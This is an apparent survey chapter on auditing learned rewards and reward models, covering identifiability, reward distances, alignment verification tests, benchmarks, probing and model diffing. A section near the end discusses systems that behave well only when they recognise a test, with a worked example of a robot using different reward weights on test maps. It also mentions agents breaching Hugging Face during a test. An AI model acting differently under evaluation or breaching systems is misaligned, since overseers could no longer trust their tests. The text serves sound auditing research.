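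An auditor who read the shaped rewards one at a time would report that the reward function favours reaching B and discourages leaving it. In the original function, the only reward comes from leaving B. Yet the same behaviour is optimal under both functions. Shaping lowers the discounted total reward of every endless run by the potential of its starting state (a finished task counts as endless, with rewards of 0 from then on). The value of every option in a given state therefore shifts by the same amount, so their order doesn't change.

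The auditor should therefore compare whole courses of action. Suppose the agent at A can also go straight to C for a reward of 0.7. Shaping does not change that reward, because A and C both have a potential of 0. The route through B is better under either function, earning 0.9 rather than 0.7.

### Which comparisons remove the ambiguity

If people compare only complete runs that start at A, nobody can tell the two functions apart, but comparing single steps distinguishes them. Under the original rewards, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people will prefer the step from B to C about 73% of the time. Under the shaped rewards, they would almost never prefer it, because it scores −9 and the other step scores 9.

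Skalse and colleagues proved that if people choose exactly as the formula says, comparisons between clips of every length determine the reward for every step that can happen. The lengths need to vary because, as Knox and colleagues point out, adding a constant to every reward raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount and changes no choice. In the earlier vehicle example, adding 2 to every reward would fit the same comparisons between equally long clips, but it would turn the loss of 1 point per step into a gain of 1, so the vehicle would do best by never arriving. Developers often avoid this problem by making every run equally long, so that the constant does no harm.

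Noise in people's choices helps identify the best behaviour. Knox and colleagues show that error-free comparisons of outcomes can fail to do so, using the example of a safe action that earns 0 and a risky one that earns either 11 or −10 with equal chances. The risky action is better because it averages 0.5. If the win were worth 9, the average would be −0.5 and the safe action would be better. In both versions, people would rank the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss, so repeating the comparisons would not reveal which action is better.

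With Bradley–Terry noise, the size of the gap determines how often people choose the worse outcome, so in principle the gap can be estimated from their choices. In this case, though, the frequencies are tiny. People would pick the safe result over the win about 17 times in a million if the win is worth 11, and about 123 times in a million if it is worth 9. Telling the two values apart would take tens of thousands of repetitions of one question. It would also require assuming that the formula holds for such rare choices, when accidental clicks are more common than the errors it describes.

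It is far easier to ask whether the person would prefer the risky action or the safe one before anyone knows the outcome. The answer reverses between the two versions. Judgements based on regret make this comparison automatically, because they rate the decision and ignore luck. Knox and colleagues proved that if people do choose by regret, such judgements always identify the best policies, with or without noise.

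The table gives the main results of Skalse and colleagues, which assume unlimited data and a correct rule for how people choose. Every source also leaves undetermined the rewards for steps that cannot occur.

| Feedback | What else it leaves open | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of stretches of any length | Nothing | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state | Yes |
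| Numerical totals for complete runs | Shaping with a potential of 0 at every starting state | Yes |
| Choices between gambles over complete runs | The same shaping as for noisy comparisons of complete runs, and the scale of the reward | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of stretches | The scale, and in some environments everything except the order of the single rewards and which of them are 0 | Not always |
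| Behaviour of a noisily rational person | All shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible outcomes | Yes |
| Behaviour of a perfectly rational person | Any change that keeps the same actions best | Yes |

The last column assumes that the environment stays the same. Suppose a robot driving up a ramp is equally likely to reach the top or slip back. The true reward is 1 for reaching the top and 0 for slipping, an average of 0.5. A learned reward of −10 for reaching the top and 11 for slipping also averages 0.5, so a noisily rational person would behave identically under either. If someone resurfaces the ramp and the robot now reaches the top nine times in ten, the true average rises to 0.9 and the learned average drops to −7.9.

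Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that when a system learns its reward from behaviour alone, the learned average reward for any action whose outcome probabilities have changed could be any number. The result assumes that the reward can vary with the outcome, so a developer who rules that out avoids this particular failure. Having people compare short clips would also expose the error, because they would see an arrival and a slip in separate clips. Before accepting a reward learned from demonstrations, an auditor should ask where the developer plans to use it, because good results in the training environment don't show that the reward will be right elsewhere.

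### Whether a choice shows a value or a mistake

All of these results take the rule that links values with behaviour as given. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens if a system has to learn the rule as well. They call the rule a planner, a function that takes a reward and returns a way of acting, with the person's skill and bias built in. The system observes only the resulting behaviour, p(R), where p is the planner and R the reward, and has to infer both p and R from it.

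A man who carries an umbrella on every wet day may value staying dry and plan well. But he would act the same way if he loved getting soaked and planned so badly that he always did the opposite of what would please him. Formally, if a planner p maps a reward R to behaviour, we can define an opposite planner −p by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so a planner with a reward and the opposite planner with the opposite reward produce identical behaviour in every situation. If the man wants to stay dry but an assistant settles on the wrong pair, it would hide his umbrella to help him get wet.

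Other pairs of planner and reward fit the man's behaviour just as well. One combines a reward of 0 for everything with a planner that ignores rewards and does what the man does. Another combines a reward of 1 for whatever action the man takes with a planner that picks the action with the largest immediate reward. In general, for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. Without assumptions about the planner, an agent can't guarantee a shortfall of less than half the worst possible, because whatever it does, some reward that fits the evidence would make its shortfall at least that large.

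When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually choose the simplest, so Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether that works here. They measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any program for the true pair determines the man's behaviour, and a few extra instructions turn it into a program for one of the silly pairs above. The silly pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.

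The true pair of planner and reward is probably not simple, because it has to specify every bias numerically. In one experiment, seeing an irrelevant number changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to include that difference. A preference for simplicity would then favour the silly pairs over the true one.

This last step is a conjecture, supported by informal arguments about how complicated human bias is. The proofs also need a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true pair has the shortest description. The result about opposites is more secure because it doesn't depend on how complicated human bias is. Turning a planner and a reward into their opposites adds only two minus signs to the program, so simplicity can't distinguish what someone wants from the reverse.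 Some people have proposed requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, which excludes the two silly pairs described here but not the opposite pair.

### What can break the tie

Watching the person in more environments reduces the ambiguity in the table if the learner holds the planner fixed. With demonstrations from the ramp both before and after resurfacing, it could then rule out the reward of −10 for arriving. But the opposite planner with the opposite reward makes the same predictions as the original pair on every ramp, so demonstrations on more ramps can't distinguish the two pairs.

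Richer feedback has a similar limit. Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two sources, such as estimates of each action's value and numerical totals for complete runs, leaves less ambiguity than using either alone if each settles something the other leaves open. But they also found that most sources have similar gaps within a single environment. The argument about planners applies to comparisons too, because clicking on the better of two answers is itself an action. A labeller who chooses according to Bradley–Terry and one who reliably clicks on the answer they like less could produce the same data from opposite values.

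Learning a reward from feedback requires assuming something about people that the data can't show. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions "normative assumptions", and they note that humans must share some, because people often agree about who is acting irrationally. One such assumption, built into the Bradley–Terry formula, is that people tend to choose what they value more. This is hard to object to for most purposes, but people disagree about the details of what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which people changed their minds about the rational answer to a puzzle after hearing an argument. Whoever chooses the planner therefore puts some of their own judgement into the learned reward.

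A reward model's accuracy on fresh comparisons supports its scores and the formula relating them to people's choices only as a pair, though a developer may offer that accuracy as evidence that the model captured people's values. Testing the formula separately requires knowing the reward in advance, as Knox and colleagues did in their delivery game, but even they had to assume that the players wanted the money.

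Looking at how an agent reached a decision can also help identify its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls, staying in the round. She may want to win, in which case she estimates her chances from the cards and calls if they are above a half. Or she may want to flatter her opponent, Bob, by losing to him, in which case she estimates her chances from his manner and calls if they are below a half. She calls either way, because her cards are strong and Bob's confidence suggests to her that his are better. Reading her procedure would show which motive she has, as long as the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really is that, but human brains and neural networks don't come with such labels.

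### When the assumed person is slightly wrong

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) derives the exact conditions under which a system that learns from behaviour can still infer a sound reward from a wrong model of the person. It covers the three standard models, which treat people as perfectly rational, as noisily rational, or as balancing reward against randomness in their behaviour. All three tolerate some errors, but even a mild error in the assumed discount or the assumed effects of actions can lead to a very large error in the reward.

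In the example with A, B and C, the original and shaped rewards are equivalent only at a discount of 0.9. At 0.5, the route through B is worth 0.5 under the original rewards, so an agent should take the direct exit for 0.7. Under the shaped rewards, the same route is worth 9 + 0.5 × (−9) = 4.5, so the agent goes through B. A learner that assumes a discount of 0.9 has no reason to choose one function over the other, but if the true discount is 0.5, only one of them leads to the right choice.

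Errors of this kind are likely in practice. Skalse and Abate cite extensive research suggesting that people don't discount at a constant rate, though most inference methods assume they do. People comparing single replies don't have to consider discounting, so their choices don't reveal a discount rate. Knox and colleagues note that anyone who later uses scores learned from these comparisons to plan over several steps has to choose a discount rate without evidence from the data.

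This seems less reassuring than Hong and colleagues' finding that small errors in the human model usually did little damage. But Skalse and Abate object to the ordinary distance that Hong and colleagues used to measure damage, because rewards can be close on that measure and still lead to very different behaviour. They also call the assumption about how people respond to reward opaque and largely unexamined. Since Hong and colleagues also ran experiments, many everyday errors are probably mild and a few specific ones severe. An auditor should first ask about the discount and the assumed effects of actions.

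### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Ordinary distance is a misleading way to compare rewards. Multiplying a reward by 100 puts it far from the original, although both rank all policies identically. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for the same action are close together, although one encourages the action and the other discourages it. A useful distance has to remove differences that don't affect how policies are ranked before comparing rewards.

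EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, does this in two stages. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced it as a way to compare rewards without training a policy on either. The first stage replaces each reward with a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from distributions the user picks. When a shaped reward is put into this formula, every Φ cancels. The second stage computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms and returns √((1 − ρ)/2). The result is 0 for rewards that agree perfectly, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites, and it does not depend on the scale of the rewards.

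EPIC can be computed without knowing how the environment works. But because it draws states at random, it may evaluate the reward for a step that can't occur, such as a jump across a building. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that this tests learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate. Its alternative, DARD, draws the next states from the environment's actual behaviour.

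Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, went further and defined a family of distances that also ignore how an action's average reward divides among its outcomes. One member of the family starts by choosing any policy π, such as acting at random, and computes

c(R)(s, a) = average over s′ of [ R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′) ]

where V(s) is the discounted total that π would collect from s under R. In the running example, an agent at A that picks between its two options at random has V(A) = 0.8 under both reward functions. V(B) is 1 under the original and −9 under the shaped one. The standardised reward for going from A to B is 0 − 0.8 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 in the first case and 9 − 0.8 + 0.9 × (−9) = 0.1 in the second. The direct exit comes to −0.1 in both, and the step from B to C comes to 0. The alarming 9 and −9 have gone, and what remains is a mild preference for going through B.

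To get a STARC distance, one then divides each standardised reward by its overall size and measures how far apart the results are. The distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies alike. It also limits the harm from using the wrong reward. Suppose an agent trained on R₂ moves from policy π₁ to policy π₂, which does at least as well under R₂. Write J₁ for a policy's expected total under R₁. Then

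J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (best J₁ − worst J₁) · distance

where U is a constant that depends on the environment and the version of the distance. If U times the distance is 0.1, the move costs at most a tenth of the gap between the best and worst policies. There is a matching lower bound, so a large distance means that some move that looks acceptable under R₂ does real damage under R₁.

EPIC also has an upper bound, but it grows with the size of the individual rewards. In the running example, the shaped rewards have an overall size of about 12.7, while the best and worst policies from A differ by only 0.2, so a bound based on size could be useless.

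| Distance | Inputs besides the two rewards and the discount | Differences it ignores | Correlation with actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Distributions over states and actions | Shaping, scale | 0.778 |
| DARD | Distributions over states and actions, and the environment's behaviour | Shaping, scale | 0.782 |
| STARC, in the version above | A policy, and the environment's behaviour or samples from it | Shaping, scale, division among outcomes | 0.856 |

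The correlations come from 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small artificial environments, where Skalse and colleagues could calculate the loss. When they kept EPIC's first stage but changed how they scaled and compared the results, the correlation fell from 0.778 to 0.052, so an audit report that cites a distance should give the exact formula.

STARC distances are also hard to interpret in larger environments. Skalse and colleagues estimated them by sampling in a simulated robot-arm task, using variants of one known reward. A shaped copy, whose true distance is 0, had an estimated distance of about 0.90. A reward with a second, less important target scored 1.26, a random reward 1.38 and the exact opposite 1.71. The estimates rank the rewards correctly, but an auditor who treated 0.90 as a real difference would have rejected an equivalent reward. Running the same estimate on a deliberately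 shaped copy would give the auditor a baseline for equivalent rewards.

The method is simple for a reward model that scores single replies. Each prompt is a state, each answer ends the task, and V is the average score of a fixed set of answers to that prompt. If one model scores three answers 5, 4 and 3 and another scores them −2, −4 and −6, subtracting each model's average leaves 1, 0, −1 and 2, 0, −2, which are identical after rescaling. Subtracting the average also removes the arbitrary difference in scores between tax and gardening prompts, but the result covers only the prompts and answers that someone tried.

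Each of these distances compares two reward functions, and nobody has a person's true values written as one. An auditor can still measure the distance between two reward models trained on the same data from different base models. The auditor can also test the training procedure by writing an artificial reward, generating choices from it, running the developer's procedure on those choices and measuring how close the learned reward comes to the artificial one. Success would show that the procedure works for simulated people who choose by the auditor's rule, but not how well that rule describes real people.

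## Testing a learned reward or policy by asking questions

An auditor may sometimes need to know only whether a system will act as a person wants, not its whole reward function. A short test might settle that, much as a driving test does for a new driver. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) worked out when such a test can prove that a robot is aligned with a human.

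### What the test has to establish

Their definition judges the robot by the human's reward function. A policy π is ε-aligned if

V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state s

As before, V* is the best possible total from a given state, and V^π is the total that the robot's policy collects from there. A robot that meets the condition with ε = 0 is exactly aligned. The condition covers every state, so a robot that does well from its usual starting point but badly after a wrong turn doesn't meet it.

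Brown and colleagues make two assumptions that let a few answers determine the rest. The first is that the robot is a rational agent, meaning that it has its own reward function and takes only actions that are best under it. The second is that the human and the robot compute reward as a weighted sum of the same features, such as the colours of the cells on a map, so their reward functions can differ only in the weights.

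A rational robot is exactly aligned if every policy that is optimal under its reward is also optimal under the human's. The rewards that meet this condition form the "aligned reward set". It would not be enough to require only that the human's preferred policy be optimal under the robot's reward. If the robot's reward is 0 everywhere, every policy is optimal, so the robot would meet this weaker condition and might still do anything.

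### An example with two routes

Suppose a robot has to cross a map by one of two routes, and rewards are not discounted. Route a has 4 white cells, and route b has 1 white cell and 1 grey cell. The weights below give the reward for each white cell and each grey cell.

| Agent | Weights (white, grey) | Total for route a | Total for route b | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | (−1, −4) | −4 | −5 | a |
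| First robot | (−1, −5) | −4 | −6 | a |
| Second robot | (−1, −2) | −4 | −3 | b |

The first robot passes the comparison and the second fails. Route a has 3 more white cells and 1 fewer grey cell than route b, so a robot passes exactly when 3 × (white weight) − (grey weight) is above 0. This value is 1 for the human, 2 for the first robot and −1 for the second. Under the human's weights, the second robot loses only 1 point by taking route b, so if this is the only choice on the map, a tester who set ε at 1 would accept the second robot.

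Passing this test doesn't guarantee alignment on another map. If the choice is between 9 white cells and 2 grey ones, the human prefers the grey route, which scores −8 while the white route scores −9. The first robot takes the white route because its weights give the grey one −10. A robot with weights (1, 0) would also pass the original comparison, but only because its weights reward every white cell it enters. On a map that let it wander, it might keep collecting that reward and never reach its destination.

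A complete test therefore compares every best action in each state with every worse action there. For each pair, the tester computes the difference in expected feature counts, and the robot's weights must give that difference a positive total. Many of these conditions are redundant, and Brown and colleagues remove them by linear programming. In one example, a robot has to reach a goal on an island without entering the surrounding water, and two comparisons are enough. One tests whether the robot would rather reach the goal than visit more white cells, and the other tests whether it prefers white cells to water. The same two comparisons work for any rational robot with these features.

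Passing all the conditions proves exact alignment, but an aligned robot can still fail the test. Suppose the human is indifferent between two best actions and the robot always takes one of them. How the robot ranks the other action doesn't matter, but the test checks that ranking too, so the robot can fail because of it.

Brown and colleagues proved that exact verification is possible with four kinds of query. In the table, k is the number of features and d is the largest number of states that can follow one action.

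| What the tester can ask for | How the test works | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's reward weights | Check the conditions directly | 1 |
| The robot's reward in chosen states | Solve for the weights, then check them | At most k |
| The robot's values for states and actions | Work back to the rewards, then to the weights | At most k(d + 1) |
| The robot's preferences between routes | Each answer checks one condition | Few, since the number grows logarithmically |

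### Watching what the robot does

Often a tester can only put the robot in a state and see what it does. Brown and colleagues proved that no finite number of such observations can verify exact alignment, because a robot that acts at random might happen to choose well every time. For example, a robot that takes the wrong route in 1% of its runs would still pass 100 trials about 37% of the time.

On a small map, access to the robot's action probabilities would solve this, because the tester could check every state for bad actions with a probability above 0. A language model would always fail this check, because the usual last step of its computation gives every token some probability. Only the approximate version, with ε above 0, is realistic for language models.

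A tester who can check only a robot's actions can still choose states where those actions are informative. Brown and colleagues compared three ways of choosing them on random grids. The most accurate was based on machine teaching, which looks for the demonstrations that would teach a learner most about the human's reward. It needed fewer questions than testing every state where the best action scores far above the average one. Its accuracy was nearly perfect, but it could still pass a misaligned robot.

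Two test environments can be enough to verify approximate alignment across an infinite family of environments, if the tester can build any environment and see the robot's entire policy in each. In almost every state of both environments, the robot can either stay put or take a gamble that leads to the human's favourite state with probability α and otherwise to the human's least favourite.

Suppose the human's rewards run from 0 to 1 and one state is worth 0.6. In the first environment α is 0.55 in that state, so an aligned robot should stay. In the second α is 0.65, so it should gamble. A robot that answers correctly everywhere must value this state between 0.55 and 0.65 on its own scale, and its values for the other states are bounded in the same way. With a discount factor of 0.9, this guarantees alignment with ε = 1, compared with a largest possible total reward of 10. The guarantee extends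 to environments with different actions, effects and starting points, as long as the states and the human's reward stay the same. The count of two queries is a little misleading, because each query requires a choice in every state, and the human must already know what every state is worth.

Most people can't write down such a list, so Brown and colleagues propose asking them for preferences and distilling the answers into a test. They tried this in a driving simulator. With a simulated human, the best tests made no errors, and one of them needed only 6 of the 100 questions the human had answered. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%.

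### What carries over to neural reward models

Nobody knows how to use the proof on a reward model, because an auditor would have to express a person's values as weights on the few thousand features that the model's earlier layers compute. In other respects, a reward model seems well suited to this method. It outputs rewards by design, and its last layer is usually linear, so its score is a weighted sum of features. Brown and colleagues note that a neural network can learn such features.

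Without shared features, an answer to one question barely constrains the others. In the route example, a single comparison ruled out every robot whose weights broke one inequality. A neural network that correctly ranks two answers about tax could still get a similar pair wrong. Exhaustive token search avoids this problem only because one-token answers are few enough to list.

An auditor can still use comparisons to test a reward model, by showing it two answers and checking whether it gives the higher score to the one people prefer. This works even though equivalent rewards may have different scores. The test gives a success rate for questions like those it includes, but no proof about other questions.

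Reward-model benchmarks are large collections of such comparisons. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), one of the most widely used, has 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the reward model scores four answers and passes if the only correct one gets the highest score, so random scoring would pass 25% of the time. The prompts test factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. A final group has several right answers, as in "Name a color of the rainbow". For these, the reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones. If one right answer scored well above the others, a policy trained on those scores could learn to give only that answer, such as "red".

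Much of this testing measures competence more than values. Malik and colleagues chose questions with checkable answers partly because human preferences are subjective, and they kept the safety questions conservative where users might disagree about the right response. This makes the answer key easier to defend, but it also makes a high score weak evidence about contested values. Two reward models could agree on every question and still differ in how much weight they give to a user's freedom or a relative's feelings.

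### Changing the question without changing its meaning

A fixed benchmark also doesn't show whether a reward model would prefer the same answer if the prompt or the answers were worded differently. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Auditor* by altering the questions and measuring the reward model's confidence, the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula assigns to the better answer.

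Five of the ten alterations imitate noise in prompts by adding emphasis marks, extra spaces around punctuation, a random username, a random web link, or typing errors. The other five rewrite the answers by making them longer, adding structured formatting, substituting synonyms, translating them, or both translating and restructuring them.

Suppose adding a web link lowers the confidence on one pair of answers from 0.80 to 0.70, a drop of 0.10. Reward Auditor computes this difference for every pair and tests whether the average drop could be due to chance. If the link had no systematic effect, a drop would be as likely as an equal rise, so the program flips the sign of each difference at random, recomputes the test statistic, and repeats this many times. If 4 of 999 rounds give a statistic at least as large as the original, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. The program then corrects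 for running ten tests on each model. It also reports an effect size, the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the differences.

Zang and colleagues audited 26 reward models. On chat questions, translating the answers significantly lowered the confidence of 22 models, and replacing words with synonyms did the same for 20. Noise in the prompts had less effect, although 15 models were vulnerable to at least one kind. The models were much steadier on mathematics and code than on chat and safety, where judgements depend more on values.

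A high benchmark score did not prevent these problems. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest score Malik and colleagues reported, 84.1, but its confidence dropped significantly under six of the ten alterations. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 75.8 and had no significant drops.

A drop in confidence isn't always a fault. A model whose confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.70 still prefers the same answer, and expanding or translating an answer may change its quality. A model that shows no significant drop also isn't necessarily robust. One model's effect size of 0.192 was not significant, while another's of 0.109 was, probably because the correction sets a separate threshold for each test. To certify a reward model, an auditor would have to fix the largest acceptable drop in advance and show that the actual drop is smaller.

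### Whether the scores predict the trained policy

Users interact with the policy, so a test of the reward model is most useful if it predicts how a policy trained on that model will behave. The first RewardBench predicted this poorly. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results after training.

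RewardBench 2 scores predict well how a reward model will perform in one use, best-of-N sampling, where a policy writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose from 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, and the models' benchmark scores correlated strongly with their results on those tests.

The results of PPO training were harder to predict from benchmark scores. Among 17 reward models, those with very low scores produced poor policies, but all the reasonably good ones produced policies of similar quality, except when the reward model and the policy had different starting models. In those cases, even some reward models with top scores failed to improve the policy. The two starting models came from the same version of Llama and differed only in their later training, so an auditor should ask exactly which starting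 model was used for the reward model and which for the policy.

Best-of-N sampling does not change how the policy answers, but PPO moves the policy towards new answers. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that the reward model may be less accurate on these new answers.

The effect of a reward model's error also depends on the policy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed which answers become more likely during training in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. Suppose a policy's answers to a prompt score 3 on average, and the reward model wrongly gives the better of two other answers 1 and the worse one 2. Training will usually make both less likely because both score below average, so the error may do no harm. Errors about answers that the policy almost never writes also have little effect. An erroneously low score for a mediocre answer can even help,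 by stopping the policy from settling on that answer before it finds a better one.

Shang and colleagues adjusted the usual accuracy measure to stop penalizing some harmless errors, and tested it with 13 reward models and four small language models. The adjusted measure generally predicted the gains from training better, but its correlations with those gains stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. The experiment used another reward model, ArmoRM, in place of true human values. ArmoRM is an unreliable standard, because replacing words with synonyms lowered its confidence in the audit by Zang and colleagues.

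Checking a reward model's reasons may reveal more than checking its verdicts. Some reward models are language models that write an explanation before they choose. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, which scored 88.5 and 87.9 on a two-answer version of RewardBench 2. It then used each to train the same policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on outside tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

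A judge can choose the better reply for a bad reason. In one of Lai and colleagues' examples, a user has frozen during a presentation, and the better reply offers comfort. A judge might choose that reply because it has bullet points, and a policy trained on this judge could learn to write bullet points instead of offering comfort. On the benchmark, RRM-32B's reasons failed to match the reference in 36.7% of its correct verdicts, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B. Rewarding a judge only for correct verdicts can make this worse. In one case, such training raised accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5% but also raised the share of correct verdicts with mismatched reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%.

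Lai and colleagues combined verdicts and reasons in a fidelity score, which correlated much more strongly with policy results than accuracy did. But they compared only a few judges, and had trained some of them to score well on this kind of measure. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, both wrote the reference reasons and decided whether the judges' reasons matched them. A judge's written reason also may not be what produced its verdict.

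| Test of the reward model | Reward models | Use | How well the test predicted the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 (Malik and colleagues) | 113 | Best of 16 answers | Correlation of 0.87 |
| RewardBench 2 (Malik and colleagues) | 17 | PPO training | Policies were similar for scores from 49.8 to 68.5, and worse after a mismatch in starting models |
| Accuracy, standard and adjusted (Shang and colleagues) | 13 | Training of four language models | Correlations below 0.4, some negative |
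| RewardBench 2, verdicts only (Lai and colleagues) | A handful | Training of one language model | Correlation of 0.382 |
| RewardBench 2, verdicts and reasons (Lai and colleagues) | A handful | Training of one language model | Correlation of 0.924 |
| Reward Auditor's risk score (Zang and colleagues) | 10 | PPO training with altered prompts and answers | Rank correlation of −0.881, so higher risk went with worse results |

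The last figure probably overstates how well the risk score predicts results, because Zang and colleagues picked five low-risk and five high-risk models and left out those in between. It also measures how much worse a policy did after training with alterations than without them, so it doesn't rank the policies by overall quality. A newer benchmark, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), claims to match both best-of-N and PPO results much more closely than its rivals do.

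Most of these studies judged policies by general quality or by tests of ability such as mathematics and coding. An auditor has to test the policy directly for particular values to know whether they passed to it from the reward model.

### When a system can tell a test from ordinary use

Every test so far assumes that the system answers test questions as it would act elsewhere. A robot could satisfy the test's two formal assumptions, rationality and linear rewards, and still pass the test while following a different reward elsewhere. Suppose its weights for white and grey cells are (−1, −5) on test maps and (−1, −2) on all others. The robot is rational, and its reward is a weighted sum of four features, because it counts cells on test maps separately from cells elsewhere. The human doesn't make that distinction, so the assumption of shared features fails. Asking more questions won't reveal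 the difference, since every answer on a test map depends only on the first pair of weights.

The two-environment test is especially easy to recognise as a test, because real tasks rarely offer a choice between standing still forever and gambling on the best and worst states in the world. The proof is possible because the tester can build any environment, but that freedom also allows environments that look nothing like real tasks.

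A system can do better on tests than in use without any intent to deceive, for example if developers tune a reward model to a public benchmark. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the old and new RewardBench matched less closely for outside models than for models they had trained themselves, which they took as a possible sign of such tuning. They drew about 70% of the new benchmark's prompts from unreleased conversations between people and AI models.

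In 2026, Zang and colleagues showed that a random username or web link can be enough to change a reward model's confidence. A reward model may therefore score test prompts differently from real ones if the test prompts are tidier. This evidence is indirect, because the study did not test whether any model recognised an evaluation.

There is more reason to worry about a policy than about a learned reward. Reinforcement learning changes how the policy acts in the situations that developers grade. If those situations look different from ordinary use, the policy can learn to behave well only when signs of grading are present. A capable agent may also do more during a test than answer the questions, as the OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face did.

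An auditor can test for some of this with the paired method from Reward Auditor. They would give the system many requests, each written once in the format of a known benchmark and once as an ordinary user would write it, and check for a systematic difference in the results. Drawing the requests from real conversations and mixing them into normal traffic would make the test harder to recognise. A consistent difference would show that the format matters, but not why. Finding no difference would rule out only the cues the auditor varied, and a policy that relies on another cue, such as the date or the absence of earlier messages, would still pass.

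## Looking inside the model and comparing it before and after training

A policy that behaves well only during tests must respond to some sign that it is being tested. An auditor with access to the network's internals can look for that response in two ways. With probing, the auditor checks the model's activations for one chosen kind of information. With model diffing, the auditor compares the model before and after a stage of training to find what that stage changed.

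### What a probe can show

A reward model's score is usually a weighted sum, w · h, where h is the list of features that its earlier layers compute and w is the list of weights in its last layer. A probe is a small classifier trained on h to predict something else, such as whether the answer is harmful, without changing the reward model. If the probe predicts harm accurately on new answers, h contains information about harm.

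Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, built a benchmark called MRMBench from six such probes, for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained each probe on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled answers and tested it on about 1,000 others. In the easier version, where every question has two possible labels, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 averaged 79.6% and its Llama baseline averaged 75.2%. The comparison is hard to interpret because Huo and colleagues also describe their baselines as having had preference training. If the baselines had not had it, these scores would suggest that most of the information was there before preference training.

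Some of the scores may mean very little. Probes on five reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, and probes on two scored exactly 54.5% on harmlessness. These probes were probably giving nearly every answer the more common label. An auditor should always compare a probe's accuracy with the percentage of answers that have that label.

Even an accurate probe shows only that information is present, not that the reward model uses it. Suppose h has two numbers, one for how relevant an answer is and one for how harmful it is, and the last layer computes

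score = 2 × relevance + 0 × harm

A probe could detect harm perfectly from the reward model's activations even if harm had no effect on the score. To find out whether the model uses this information, the auditor has to change it and see whether the score changes. This is easy in the last layer, where the score is a linear function of the activations h with weights w. If v is the direction that the probe reads as harm, moving h by δ along v changes the score by δ × (w · v). A result near 0 means that this direction has little effect on the score, though harm might still affect it through another direction that the probe didn't pick. For an earlier layer, the auditor has to make the change and rerun the rest of the network.

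Huo and colleagues tried to show, without making such changes, which values a reward model relies on. They grouped the h of labelled answers into clusters for each of the six qualities, and measured how close a new answer's h is to the centre of each cluster. A question about making a pipe bomb falls close to the harmlessness clusters, which they take to mean that the reward relies on harmlessness. This doesn't follow, because closeness shows only that the new h resembles earlier ones.

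The distances do seem useful for detecting when a reward model is scoring unfamiliar answers. When Huo and colleagues dropped answers far from every centre during PPO training, the trained policy beat the starting model in 62.5% of comparisons. It won 57.3% with ordinary PPO and 54.3% when they dropped the same number of answers at random.

### Subtracting one model from another

An auditor can only train a probe for a value that somebody has thought of and labelled, but model diffing doesn't need a list of candidate values. One of the simplest diffing methods is Diff Mining (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), which compares a fine-tuned language model with its base model. At each point in a text, a language model gives every token a raw score, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the token more likely to come next. With the recommended settings, the method has four steps.

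1. Run both models over the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary web texts, which gives 30,000 positions.
2. At each position, subtract the base model's logit for every token from the fine-tuned model's logit.
3. Keep the 100 tokens whose logits rose most.
4. Count how often each token appears in these lists, and report the 100 most frequent.

Suppose one of the texts begins "The train leaves from". Both models give "platform" a logit of 9, but "chocolate" has a logit of −4 in the base model and −1 in the fine-tuned one. Both models will almost certainly write "platform", so the change is visible only when we subtract the base model's logits from the fine-tuned model's and see that "chocolate" rose by 3. One such rise could be noise, but if "chocolate" keeps rising in texts about trains, tax and football, the fine-tuning probably had something to do with chocolate.

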